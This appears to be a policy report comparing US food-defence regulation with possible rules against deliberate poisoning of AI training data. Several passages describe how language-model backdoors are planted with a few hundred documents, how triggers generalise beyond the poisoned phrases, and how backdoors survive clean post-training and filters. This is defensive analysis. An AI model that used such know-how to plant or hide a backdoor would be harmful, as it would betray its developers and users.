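A developer can quarantine a data source on suspicion alone, because it can usually do without one source. It should keep a sealed copy, though, because investigators can use the poisoned documents to work out what to search for elsewhere and may find the trigger in them.

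If a developer has already trained a model on the source, knowing the trigger makes testing much easier. The developer should try the trigger in thousands of requests, because a backdoor may work on only some of them.

While testing, the developer can block the trigger, stop the model from running commands, or return users to an older version. Blocking only the phrases found in the poisoned documents may not be enough. For one group of models, Hughes and colleagues put phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" in the poisoned training data, then used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the data, as the trigger.

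Removing the backdoor from the model is harder. According to Reese and colleagues, doing so without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, and some of the vulnerability may remain. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in an agent survived a full course of clean post-training. Graf and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

After finding poisoned data, a developer could return to the last checkpoint saved before training reached any of it and continue with clean data. This helps little if the poison was scattered through pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, the first will appear, on average, 1/251 of the way through the run, or about 0.4%, so returning to a checkpoint before it would preserve almost none of the training. If the poison arrived in midtraining or post-training data, the developer can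 keep all of pretraining and repeat only the later stages.

The developer's response should depend on how severe the behaviour is. If a model slightly favours one aircraft maker, the developer could reasonably leave it in use and clean the next training corpus. If an agent might run an attacker's command, the developer should immediately remove its access to computers. The developer should also retrain the agent unless strong evidence shows that a cheaper repair has worked.

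### Plans that exist only on paper

A developer can plan all these measures and still be unprotected. In September 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in four leading coding agents, described in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). Add-on marketplaces fixed each add-on to a reviewed version, identified by a hash. The agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it. The equivalent for a training corpus would be keeping a list of hashes but never comparing them with the data.

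Missing records are another sign. In one of FDA's examples, a plant's plan relies on background checks at every vulnerable step. A manager finds no monitoring records and discovers that the checks never started. The plant has to reanalyse the entire plan because it had judged its other measures sufficient on the assumption that the checks were taking place.

A perfect record can also be a sign that a check isn't working. If a second person has approved every data change within seconds, that person is probably not reading them. If marked test pages never get through the filter, the filtering team may know what they look like. A failure log that has been empty for a year is evidence of success only if someone has recently caused a failure on purpose and seen it appear in the log.

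If a measure needs repeated correction, it probably doesn't suit the people who have to use it, as with the lock on the mixer. Engineers who need urgent access to a corpus every week will find a way around a slow approval process. Retraining them each time wouldn't secure the corpus, even if the records of corrective action were complete.

Plans also go out of date. In another of FDA's examples, a company discovers that its new badge system can't distinguish contractors from its most trusted employees, but never does the required reanalysis of the measures that depend on the system. Similarly, an AI developer's plan might list the people with access to the corpus but omit a software agent that has since begun editing it.

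## How the food regime has worked

The FDA issued its food defence rule in 2016, so there is now some evidence of what a separate programme against sabotage costs and how hard it is to run. There is much less evidence on whether the rule prevents attacks.

### Thirteen years from law to full inspections

In January 2011, Congress gave FDA 18 months to write rules on deliberate contamination. The final rule came almost four years late, and full inspections began eight years after that.

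| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2011 | FSMA became law |
| January 2012 | FDA missed the deadline for guidance on deliberate contamination |
| July 2012 | FDA missed the deadline for the rule |
| December 2013 | FDA proposed the rule |
| May 2016 | FDA issued the final rule |
| March 2019 | FDA published draft guidance |
| July 2019 | Larger companies had to comply |
| February 2020 | FDA published a second instalment of the draft guidance |
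| March 2020 | Short checklist inspections began |
| July 2020 | Businesses with fewer than 500 employees had to comply |
| July 2021 | Very small businesses had to be able to prove they were exempt |
| August 2024 | Full inspections began |

FDA planned part of the wait, giving larger companies three years to comply after the rule took effect and small businesses four. But the second instalment of guidance, which includes advice on verification, came out seven months after the larger companies' deadline, so they had to write the verification part of their plans without it.

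*Food Defense and Intentional Adulteration from a US/Global Perspective* describes two kinds of inspection. A quick check is a short set of yes/no questions that FDA uses to gather data about the industry. In a full inspection, specially trained inspectors review the whole food defence plan, decide whether it is adequate, and check whether the plant is following it. They can consult FDA's food defence experts during the inspection. A plant with a useless plan could pass a checklist that covered only whether it had one, so FDA probably learned little from the early quick checks about how well protected the food was.

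The quick checks started in the month that the COVID-19 pandemic forced FDA to cut back its inspections. The pandemic explains some of the delay, but FDA resumed standard inspections in July 2021, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), a report by the inspector general of FDA's parent department, HHS. FDA did not start full food defence inspections until three years after standard ones resumed.

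### Inspections without published results

FDA does not appear to have published results from either kind of inspection, or the number of plants it has visited. Public cases of the agency citing a company under Part 121 are also hard to find, although its database of inspection citations may contain some.

FDA has published such results before. After a round of food security inspections in October and November 2004, it reported that all 276 samples had tested negative for a range of microbes and chemicals. Fewer than 1% of firms faced official action on the food safety side of the same inspections. FDA has good reason to keep the weaknesses of individual plants secret, but an attacker would learn very little from the total number of inspections or the share of plans that inspectors judged adequate.

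The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how FDA monitors its nine main rules under FSMA (the original seven and two later ones on laboratories and food tracing). GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) reports that FDA has collected compliance data on only three of the nine, not including Part 121. For Part 117, the food safety rule, FDA publishes the share of inspected plants that have a written safety plan. That share has been fairly high since 2018.

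GAO also found that the guidance due in January 2012 was still a draft in May 2025, and that FDA had no date for finishing it. GAO interviewed 17 industry, consumer and regulatory groups about the rules in general, and 13 of them wanted more guidance. One said companies hesitate to spend money on technology or training when they are unsure what FDA requires.

FDA had no process for measuring the results of any of the nine rules. In 2016 it began working out what data it would need, but it put the work aside for more urgent business, including the pandemic. In October 2024 it created an office whose duties included measuring performance. The government announced staff cuts the following March, and by May 2025 the office no longer existed. FDA's parent department agreed with GAO that the agency should set goals for each rule and measure progress towards them.

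None of this is evidence that Part 121 has failed, since GAO did not try to measure its effects either. But it means FDA has probably lost the chance to make a simple before-and-after comparison. The agency could have inspected a random sample of plants in 2018, before anyone had to comply, and a similar sample later to see what had changed. A regulator of training data could collect a baseline cheaply by having a few developers run marked test pages through their filters before any duty took effect.

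### Too few inspections of any kind

Two recent audits found that the FDA was falling behind on food inspections. Neither covered food defence inspections separately, but a food defence programme depends on the same agency and budget.

According to HHS OIG, FDA inspected 12,595 US food facilities in 2017 and 10,151 in 2023, a fall of 19%, while the number needing inspection rose by more than 5,000. FSMA requires FDA to inspect high-risk facilities every three years and others every five. FDA missed the deadline for 26% of the high-risk facilities and 34% of the others.

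Foreign plants receive far fewer visits. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, reports an average of 917 foreign inspections a year from 2018 to 2023. The annual target was 19,200, which FDA officials called unrealistic. At the actual rate, inspectors would need about 136 years to visit each of the 125,000 foreign facilities once. Part 121 applies to foreign plants too, and FDA expected them to bear about two-thirds of its cost.

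Even the domestic totals can overstate how much FDA inspects. Nearly a third of the inspections it counted towards its domestic targets were attempts, in which an inspector arrived but could not inspect anything, often because the plant had closed.

The number of facilities with significant violations also fell, from 222 in 2017 (1.8% of those inspected) to 56 in 2023 (0.6%). HHS OIG couldn't tell whether facilities had become safer or inspectors had become less likely to find or report problems, and recommended that FDA find out. For 91% of the significant violations, FDA did not return within six months to check that the facility had fixed the problem. HHS OIG still lists all four of its recommendations as unimplemented.

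GAO's figures give a rough idea of what thorough food defence inspections might cost. An inspection of a high-risk US facility costs FDA about $28,600 on average. If a full food defence inspection cost the same, visiting the 9,800 or so facilities covered by Part 121 once would cost about $280 million. Spread over five years, that would be about $56 million a year, more than a third of the $156 million FDA spent on all its domestic food inspections in 2023.

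FDA is trying to do more with its existing staff. FDA's *Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables* (2026) includes a plan to expand inspections using state inspectors, and Food Safety Magazine reports that FDA began a trial of one-day screening visits in April 2026. Both could help with ordinary safety inspections. But a full food defence inspection needs people with specialist training, and one day may not be enough to examine a facility's food defence plan and check whether staff follow it.

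An AI regulator could visit every developer of large models, because there are far fewer of them than food plants. But it would need inspectors who could read a data pipeline's code and access logs, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

### What the rule costs

In 2016, FDA estimated that Part 121 would cost $280–490 million a year, averaged over ten years. The first year would be the most expensive, at $680–930 million, because companies would have to assess their plants and write plans. US companies would pay $90–150 million of the annual cost and foreign companies the rest. An average facility would spend $9,000–16,000 a year.

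That is not much for a business with more than $10 million in annual sales. But FDA forecast these figures before anyone had to comply, and it has not published a later estimate of what companies actually spent. The hybrid assessment method, which can reduce the number of steps that need countermeasures, may have made compliance cheaper than FDA expected, while poor guidance may have made it more expensive.

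FDA could not put a value on the benefits, because nobody knows how many attacks there would be without the rule. It did a break-even analysis instead, which asks how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost:

attacks prevented per year = annual cost ÷ damage from one attack

FDA worked this out for three sizes of attack.

| If an attack would be like | The rule pays for itself by preventing |
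|---|---|
| Past deliberate contamination in the US | 28–48 attacks a year |
| A major historical outbreak of foodborne illness | 1 or 2 attacks a year |
| A catastrophic terrorist attack with thousands of deaths | 1 attack every 270–460 years |

The first threshold is too high to meet. The largest published inventory, described below, lists 53 food attacks and threats in the United States and Canada in almost 70 years, or fewer than one a year. It omits most small cases, but FDA's rule is not meant to prevent those. The second threshold also looks too high, since someone would have to plan an attack as harmful as a major outbreak at least once a year.

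The economic case for the rule depends almost entirely on catastrophes. By FDA's figures, a catastrophic attack would do about 13,000 times as much damage as a typical past one (28 × 460, or 48 × 270). The rule would therefore justify its cost if it prevented one such attack in several centuries, but no existing record is long enough to show whether it does. If such attacks happened on average once every 300 years, there would be about a 79% chance of seeing none in 70 years. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore can't show whether the rule is well worth its cost or prevents nothing.

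The thresholds refer to attacks prevented, and the rule will not stop every attempt. If its countermeasures stopped one catastrophic attempt in five, the rule would break even at one such attempt every 54–92 years.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, gave FDA's analysis of the proposed rule 13 points out of 30. It gave one point out of five for whether FDA chose the option with the greatest net benefit or explained why it did not. That second score is a little harsh, because no agency can calculate net benefits without the probability of an attack. But FDA could still have used the break-even method to compare the rule with cheaper options, such as requiring every company to assess its plant but only some to adopt countermeasures.

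The same calculation would be useful for training data. In an invented example, a programme costs a developer $5 million a year, and a backdoor in the developer's agent would do $500 million of damage. The programme would break even if it prevented one such backdoor every 100 years. People will dispute these figures, but they can at least see which one they disagree about.

### The attacks on record

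In 1984, an Oregon commune carried out the largest biological attack on US soil by poisoning salad bars at ten restaurants. Of the 751 victims, 45 went to hospital and none died, according to Food Safety News' *Food poisoning a grim history of intentional contamination* (2025).

The 2013 case in Japan is the best evidence that one factory worker can affect thousands of people. *Updates to Dalziel's Food Defence (Defense) Events* (Lieb, 2022) records malathion in the frozen food at 2.6 million times the permitted level, though nobody died. Part 121 is designed to protect this kind of plant, and a countermeasure on the production line might have stopped the worker.

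In a third case, the person apparently did want to kill. According to *Food Defense and Intentional Adulteration from a US/Global Perspective*, a man used false identity papers to get a job at a major British manufacturer of ready meals. He and his girlfriend, a pharmacist, planned to poison the food with ricin, a toxin from castor beans. The slides date the case to January 2018. His hiring shows that someone with terrorist aims can get inside a food factory, and that identity checks may not keep them out. But the plot failed before any food was poisoned, so nobody knows whether he could have made enough ricin or added it without a colleague noticing.

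Most later cases involved grudges, extortion or mischief. In 2018, a quality control worker at an American sausage plant put dangerous objects in the sausages and then reported finding them. Between 2018 and 2020, a British farmer put metal shards in jars of baby food while trying to extort £1.4 million from the supermarket chain Tesco. Needles in Australian strawberries in 2018 led to more than 230 copycat incidents. These people could frighten the public and cost companies a lot of money without making many people ill.

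A student compiled Lieb's list to bring Dalziel's earlier count up to 2022. Adding up the deaths on it would greatly exaggerate the threat of sabotage. The list includes melamine, which was fraud, and Chinese strawberries with norovirus, which were probably an accident. One of its deadliest entries is a batch of home-brewed beer that killed 75 mourners in Mozambique in 2015. That may well have been an accident too, because bacteria can produce the listed poison, bongkrekic acid, in spoiled grain.

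### Counting rare attacks

Brainard and Hunter (2016) compiled a more careful inventory in *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies*. They searched news reports, databases and nine earlier inventories for attacks and serious threats from 1946 to mid-2015. To qualify, an incident had to be indiscriminate or affect more than four people, and a credible source had to say that someone meant to do harm.

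They found 224 incidents involving food, of which 60 were only threats. In 140 cases, someone swallowed the poison. There were 1,171 confirmed deaths, but at least 509 of these were murders during mass suicides in religious cults. Only 36 incidents had a political motive. Another 49 were extortion, which caused just one death.

The rule covers factories, but food prepared by volunteers, family, fellow believers or caterers accounted for 1,024 of the deaths. Most of the plots and threats that nobody carried out concerned factories or shop shelves. Brainard and Hunter conclude that community and private kitchens offer valuable opportunities for better protection. FDA could reply that a rule for kitchens would be impossible to enforce, and that a factory attack could be much larger than any of these incidents. Both points are fair, but the second again relies on a catastrophe that has not happened.

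Nearly half of the incidents in this inventory depend on a single report, and the researchers found a confession, conviction or indictment for only about a third of all the food and water attacks. They also seem to have recorded the Japanese case incorrectly. Their table attributes 2,843 illnesses to food imported from China, but FDA gives exactly that figure for the Japanese factory.

They may have confused two events. *Consumer Awareness of Food Defense Measures at Food Delivery Service Providers* describes an earlier scare over Chinese dumplings containing a different insecticide, in which ten people fell ill, and places the malathion case at a factory in Japan's Gunma prefecture. Such a mistake would not change the total, but one event can make up much of it, since the 2,843 reports are more than a third of all the illnesses in the table of food poisons. People linked these illnesses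 to the food, but some may have had other causes.

FDA's outbreak records are of limited help in counting sabotage. *Foodborne illness outbreaks attributed to chemical hazards in the United States, 2011–2025* (Weed, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,270 incidents that the agency had evaluated. Chemicals caused 127 of them, and 102 of those were natural toxins in seafood. A table in the paper gives two examples of "intentional acts", sweets containing drugs and the applesauce containing lead, but the paper doesn't give a total. The table lists fraud as a separate cause, although fraud was FDA's leading explanation for the applesauce. If FDA staff find it hard to classify these cases, a count of sabotage will depend partly on who classifies them.

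### Why a quiet record proves little

Neither Lieb's list nor the paper by Weed and colleagues mentions a mass poisoning through an American food factory since companies began complying with the rule in 2019. There was no such attack in the years just before the rule either, so the lack of recorded attacks since then doesn't show that the rule works.

A simple calculation shows how little a quiet period can prove. Suppose that, without the rule, someone would carry out a mass poisoning through an American factory once every 20 years on average, at random times. The chance of no attack in seven years is

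e^(−7/20) ≈ 70%

If the rule prevented half of the attacks, the chance would be

e^(−7/40) ≈ 84%

Seven years without an attack are therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the rule halves the rate of attacks as if it does nothing. It would take about 60 years without an attack to conclude with the usual 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 20 years. For a catastrophe expected once in 300 years, it would take about 900 years without one.

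Over such long periods, police may also get better at finding plots, terrorist groups may lose interest in food, and new poisons may become available. An attacker who gives up on a well-guarded factory may poison a restaurant instead, which would look like a success for Part 121 even if just as many people fell ill. Anyone the rule deterred from trying would leave no evidence.

FDA could learn more from frequent events. It could publish how many plans its inspectors found adequate, or how often staff challenged a stranger in the unannounced tests its guidance recommends. It could also collect reports of failed attempts, which Part 121 does not itself require companies to submit. This information would measure how well plants are protected, but not how many attacks the protection prevents.

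AI developers have an advantage here, because they can measure their filters directly with marked test pages. Attempts to contaminate training data also seem more common than attempts to poison food, if propaganda networks and projects such as Poison Fountain count. But backdoors that cause serious harm may be as rare as mass poisonings, and a developer that has never found one will have the same difficulty showing that its programme is the reason.

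### What companies and consultants report

Without inspection results, the best evidence of how companies responded comes from the industry itself. Ferguson (2019), in *The FSMA Intentional Adulteration Rule Is Here*, surveyed more than 300 food processors around the time of the first deadline. In the United States and Canada, 88% of the largest companies said they were ready, as did more than two-thirds of the companies elsewhere that had to comply by the same date. Among smaller North American companies with a later deadline, 71% thought they were already prepared.

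Ferguson doubted some of these answers. Several companies were confident because they held a private food safety certificate or because another government agency inspected them, but neither is enough to satisfy Part 121. Others admitted they would not know whether their paperwork was good enough until FDA reviewed it. The quick checks had not yet begun, and full inspections were five years away.

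The companies' worries are probably more reliable than their claims to be ready, because they had less reason to exaggerate their worries. They worried most about the details of the rule and the records it required, and next about how many unlikely attacks they had to consider. One processor asked about temporary staff, "With 500 hands handling the product, how can you watch all of them?" FDA's method should ease the worry about unlikely attacks, because it starts from steps in the process and doesn't require a company to list every possible plot. That many companies still worried about endless scenarios suggests that they had not understood the method or did not trust inspectors to accept it.

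Consultants have seen more of the actual assessments. *Lessons Learned from Intentional Adulteration Vulnerability Assessments (Part I)* draws on more than 30 that Pisciotta and Lane conducted, mostly for large and complex plants. Its first lesson is that an assessment turns out much better if the company consults a physical security professional. This may be true, since food scientists know little about locks and cameras, but the article also promotes the kind of service Pisciotta and Lane sell. Ferguson runs a consulting firm too, and it stands to gain business from doubts about whether companies are ready.

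Some of the other lessons are harder to attribute to self-interest. Pisciotta and Lane think FDA puts too much emphasis on cameras, which are unlikely to prevent an attack, and on terrorists who have infiltrated a plant. In the cases they reviewed, the attacker was more often an employee with a grievance that colleagues and supervisors could see. In one case, a Michigan supermarket worker mixed insecticide into ground beef to get a supervisor into trouble, and 111 people fell ill. They recommend telling staff exactly which changes in a colleague's behaviour to report, because general appeals for vigilance achieve little.

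Pisciotta and Lane's most useful observation for deciding whether to have a separate assessment is that the flow chart in a company's HACCP plan could not be relied on to include every step. Companies usually start from this chart, which lists the steps that matter for food safety, but they often changed it after the vulnerability assessment. When they looked for an attacker's opportunities, some companies seem to have discovered parts of their own process that their safety plans had missed. This is some practical evidence for FDA's argument about the syrup tank, although the consultants give no figures for how often it happened or how serious the omissions were.

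The hybrid method reportedly produced up to 90% fewer actionable process steps than FDA's list of four risky activities alone. A plant that would have had 20 steps to protect could then have as few as two.

This could mean that the simple list leads companies to waste money protecting steps that nobody could attack, or that companies use the hybrid method to justify not protecting steps that someone could. Probably both happen. "Up to 90%" is the largest reduction, so the typical one was smaller. But if two methods that FDA accepts can produce such different results for the same plant, an inspector cannot judge a plan by its number of countermeasures. The inspector has to read the reasons, which takes more time and skill. The same would be true of plans for training data.

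### Britain's voluntary guidance

Britain has dealt with the same problem mainly through advice. In 2008 the British Standards Institution, the national standards body, first published PAS 96, a guide to protecting food from deliberate attack. No law requires companies to follow it.

The guide recommends threat assessment critical control points, or TACCP. As in the American method, a team from different parts of the company studies the process step by step and decides where it needs better protection. But the team also considers who might want to attack the company and why, and rates each threat by its likelihood as well as its impact. This partly answers Dalziel's complaint that food defence leaves out the attackers, but it requires companies to guess a probability that they have little evidence for.

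PAS 96 is also much broader than Part 121. It covers fraud, extortion, counterfeiting and cybercrime as well as malicious poisoning, so it would apply to the farmer who put metal in baby food. A company can assess all these threats together, and has a commercial reason to do so well, because fraud and extortion are more likely to cost it money than terrorism is. But a team that ranks threats by likelihood may give mass poisoning little attention.

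Voluntary guidance can still become hard to avoid. *Food Defense Risk Assessment of an Edible-Coating Processing Line*, a case study that applies both TACCP and CARVER+Shock, notes that auditors check food defence under every certification standard recognised by the Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body. These standards include IFS Food and BRCGS Food, two of the best known. Many retailers buy only from certified suppliers, so a British manufacturer may have to show an auditor its food defence measures even though the law does not require them.

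There is no good way to tell which country's approach has prevented more attacks. Brainard and Hunter found 23 incidents in Britain and 53 in the United States and Canada, but nearly all of the period they studied was before PAS 96, and all of it was before anyone had to comply with Part 121. The British ricin plot happened when the voluntary PAS 96 guidance was already in place, but one foiled plot is little evidence against it, just as a few quiet years are little evidence for Part 121.

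The two systems differ more clearly in what happens when a company does nothing. FDA can demand to see a plan and act against a company that has none, whereas a British company that ignores PAS 96 risks at most losing its certificate and some customers. FDA's advantage depends on inspecting plants, and for the first five years after the larger companies' deadline it used only a checklist. During that time, a demanding private auditor may have examined a British supplier's food defence measures more closely than FDA examined the measures that the law required of an American company.

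## What AI rules already require and how a separate duty could be arranged

Several laws, standards and official guides on training data already apply to AI developers. None closely matches Part 121, but some treat deliberate contamination separately from poor quality, and several cover the pretraining corpus.

### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has one article on data quality and another on attacks. Both apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a university place or a loan.

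Article 10 covers data quality. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also have suitable practices for collecting and cleaning data and for finding biases and gaps. The article doesn't mention attackers. A poisoned document might count as an error, but a provider could work through all these requirements without considering who might have planted one.

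Article 15 covers attacks and, in a separate paragraph, errors and faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they work. Where appropriate, providers must take technical measures against data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components).

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the AI Act as dividing problems by intent, with accidents under "robustness" and attacks under "cybersecurity". They call the division artificial because the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both. The AI Act's wording is stricter for accidents, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers.

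Article 15 requires organisational as well as technical measures against errors, but mentions only technical ones against attacks. This leaves a gap for training data, since many countermeasures against insiders are organisational, such as having a second person approve changes. An explanatory recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers more broadly to "security controls", but recitals are not strictly binding. Nolte and colleagues point out that organisations using a high-risk system must also take organisational measures. However, those organisations usually start using the system long after training, when they can no longer protect the training data.

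The wording also fits insiders badly, because an employee with permission to edit the files is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The sentence on data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so a court might still apply it to employees.

Article 15 applies to pretraining only indirectly. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model has to consider model poisoning, but it normally can't see the data the model was trained on. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises to provide the necessary information and technical access. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models don't have to sign one, and this exception probably covers many free datasets.

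Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The law presumes that providers comply if they follow an approved standard, so the standards will largely determine how much work to prevent poisoning is enough.

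### Duties on general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models, and applies directly to pretraining. Providers must document where their training data came from, how they cleaned and filtered it, and how they detect unsuitable sources. They must also publish a summary of the data, but they can meet all these requirements without considering an attacker.

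Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and give the model adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model trained on as many tokens as Reflection's Beam would exceed that threshold at about 70 billion parameters. A statement by drafters of the EU's code of practice, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have these extra duties.

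The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code of Practice is voluntary. A developer that doesn't follow it must show that it meets the duties in some other way.

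The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mostly covers dangerous capabilities and model theft, but its protections against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. This very brief provision is the closest any of the European texts comes to a food defence duty for pretraining data. A developer might think it enough to compare hashes of its stored files, but that would not detect data that was already poisoned when it was collected from the web.

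### American and British advice

US federal guidance on poisoning is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* deals with deliberate attacks, so it keeps poisoning clearly separate from data quality. It classes the poisoning of generative models as a supply-chain attack, discusses data scraped from the web, and suggests checking downloads against published hashes. It gives developers a common vocabulary and a list of partial defences, but no procedure for finding weak steps in their own processes.

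The US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies issued a more practical document, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, the gradual change that makes old training data a poor guide to new cases. It explains how attackers can use lapsed domains and wiki snapshots, and recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. But its chapter on malicious modification also discusses statistical bias and duplicate records, which are usually accidents, so even security agencies apparently found it hard to separate deliberate contamination from poor data quality.

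Six large AI companies have also agreed with the White House to adopt internal controls. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether they will mention training data.

The UK government argues in its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) that AI needs its own code because it differs from ordinary software, and gives data poisoning as its first example. It expects developers to include poisoning when they analyse threats, and to check that outside suppliers follow the code. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that developers should record how they obtained public training data, for example the address of each scraped page with the date and time. Such a record would help a developer find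 everything it had taken from a bad site, though it wouldn't keep poisoned data out.

### China's thresholds and ISO's quality measures

China sets numerical limits on illegal or harmful content in training data. Its cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for public generative AI services in 2024, and they became a national standard in 2025. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or harmful. To assess its corpus, the company must have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also use software to check at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

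These limits suit common problems. A corpus would still pass if reviewers rejected 160 of their 4,000 items. The software check is more thorough. 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor, and the chance that a 10% sample would miss them all is 0.9^250, or about four in a trillion. But the software uses keywords and classifiers to look for banned content, and it can flag up to 2% of the sample without the corpus failing. For a corpus of a billion documents, that allows two million flagged documents in the sample, which would contain only about 25 poisoned ones. A harmful page also counts the same toward the limits whether its author was careless or hostile.

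The international standards series ISO/IEC 5259 defines measures of data quality for machine learning, such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness. It is voluntary, and a developer could apply it to a pretraining corpus, but it covers quality rather than attackers. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, does briefly mention security risks to data during development, according to *Development-time threats*, a guide from the non-profit software security group OWASP.

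| Text | Separates deliberate contamination from data quality? | Whom it binds | Reaches pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | No, covers quality only | Providers of high-risk systems, from late 2027 or 2028 | Mainly if the provider trained the model itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | The same providers | Indirectly, through pretrained components |
| EU documentation duties | No | Providers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for open ones | Yes |
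| EU code of practice, security chapter | Yes, but briefly | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Yes |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Joint agency advice | Mostly | Nobody | Yes |
| UK code | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Chinese standard | No | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | If the developer applies it |

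Binding rules for developers of large models therefore mostly concern data quality, and most of the texts that discuss poisoning in detail are voluntary. None of the binding rules requires a developer to go through its process step by step and explain where an attacker could succeed.

### Three ways to fill the gap

A legislature that wanted such a duty could arrange it in three main ways:

- a separate plan: developers write a plan against deliberate contamination, and specialist inspectors check it, as in food defence;
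- a combined plan: developers write one data-governance plan, which must include an assessment of what an attacker could do;
- security law alone: poisoning becomes one of the threats that developers must handle under cybersecurity law, with no plan for the data itself.

| | Separate plan | Combined plan | Security law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gaps | Contamination of unknown origin may fall between two plans | The attacker may get little attention | Text from the open web, and the choice of filters |
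| Duplicated work | Most | Least | Little, since companies already have security teams |
| Skills of the inspectors | Specialists, whom the regulator must train | Data experts who need help with security | Security experts who need help with data |
| Secrecy | Few readers, but one document lists every weak step | More readers, unless part of the plan is restricted | Established rules for handling secrets |
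| Burden on small organisations | Heaviest | Moderate | Lightest |

### The case for a separate plan

FDA made the best argument for a separate plan in 2016, when food companies asked it to accept their existing security programmes instead. These included a customs programme for protecting shipments, federal rules on dangerous chemicals, the US Department of Agriculture's food defence template, and private certificates. FDA refused because none required countermeasures at every vulnerable step in making the food. The programmes could also change at any time, so one that was good enough in 2016 might not stay that way.

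Likewise, an AI developer might have a certified data centre and excellent password control, yet not know how much planted text gets through its filters.

A separate plan also makes it easier to have specialist inspectors. FDA expected a course of about four hours to be enough for someone writing most of a food defence plan, but expected a course on vulnerability assessment to take several days. For AI, Reese and colleagues recommend a certification body or a dedicated red team, whose members attack a system to test it. These specialists would test finished models rather than inspect data plans, but both jobs require people who think like attackers.

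The inspectorate could be small if the duty covered only the developers of the most capable models. If five inspectors spent four weeks a year with each of 15 developers, the work would take 300 inspector-weeks a year, which would require about seven full-time staff.

The main drawback of having two plans is duplication, because both would describe the same pipeline and every new filter or vendor could mean updating both. FDA reduced this problem by letting companies reuse existing records and add whatever was missing. Some companies also wanted FDA to save time by checking food defence during its ordinary inspections. FDA said it would consider this, but it later set up separate full inspections.

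### The case for a combined plan

The case for a combined plan is that the same people use the same tools against deliberate contamination and accidental flaws in data, often without knowing which they are dealing with. Natanzi and Tang list malicious documents alongside biased, duplicated and low-quality data as weaknesses in data collection. Most of the defences they give for that stage, such as documentation, deduplication and provenance tracking, help with accidents as well as attacks.

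Nolte and colleagues' objection to dividing cybersecurity by intent also supports a combined plan, as does Reese and colleagues' discovery of "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker. A team that finds such a weakness has to deal with it whatever the cause, and two separate teams might each assume it was the other's job.

The assessment of attackers could shrink to a paragraph, because a few hundred poisoned documents barely affect the measures data teams use to judge success. The law would therefore have to specify what this part of the plan must contain. It could require written reasons for each step, based on the impact of an attack and the attacker's access and ability to succeed, and a test of the filters by someone outside the filtering team. Inspectors should also be able to reject a plan if this part alone is inadequate.

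Few inspectors would know enough about both data quality and security, but a regulator can bring in outside help. The EU's 2026 regulation allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to appoint independent experts and auditors for the AI systems it supervises directly. The office can also order companies to give it access to those systems and explain them.

### The case for security law alone

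*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for an Israeli security think tank, presents poisoning as a national security problem. Hershkovitz argues that governments should treat public datasets and model repositories as places a hostile state might attack, and that agencies should require controls on provenance and integrity when datasets and models are created, not only when they are used. He is particularly concerned about poison that lies dormant until a crisis.

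Security agencies know more than data regulators about hostile states, and they can act on secret intelligence. AI companies' security teams already manage access logs and report incidents, so a new duty would add relatively little work.

But Hershkovitz also explains why ordinary security law is a poor fit. Most cyberattacks require access to a protected system, whereas someone who poisons public data relies on developers to collect it as usual. Security staff can protect the stored corpus, but they rarely make the decisions that affect how much poison reaches the model, such as whether to keep readers' comments or how often to repeat a highly rated page.

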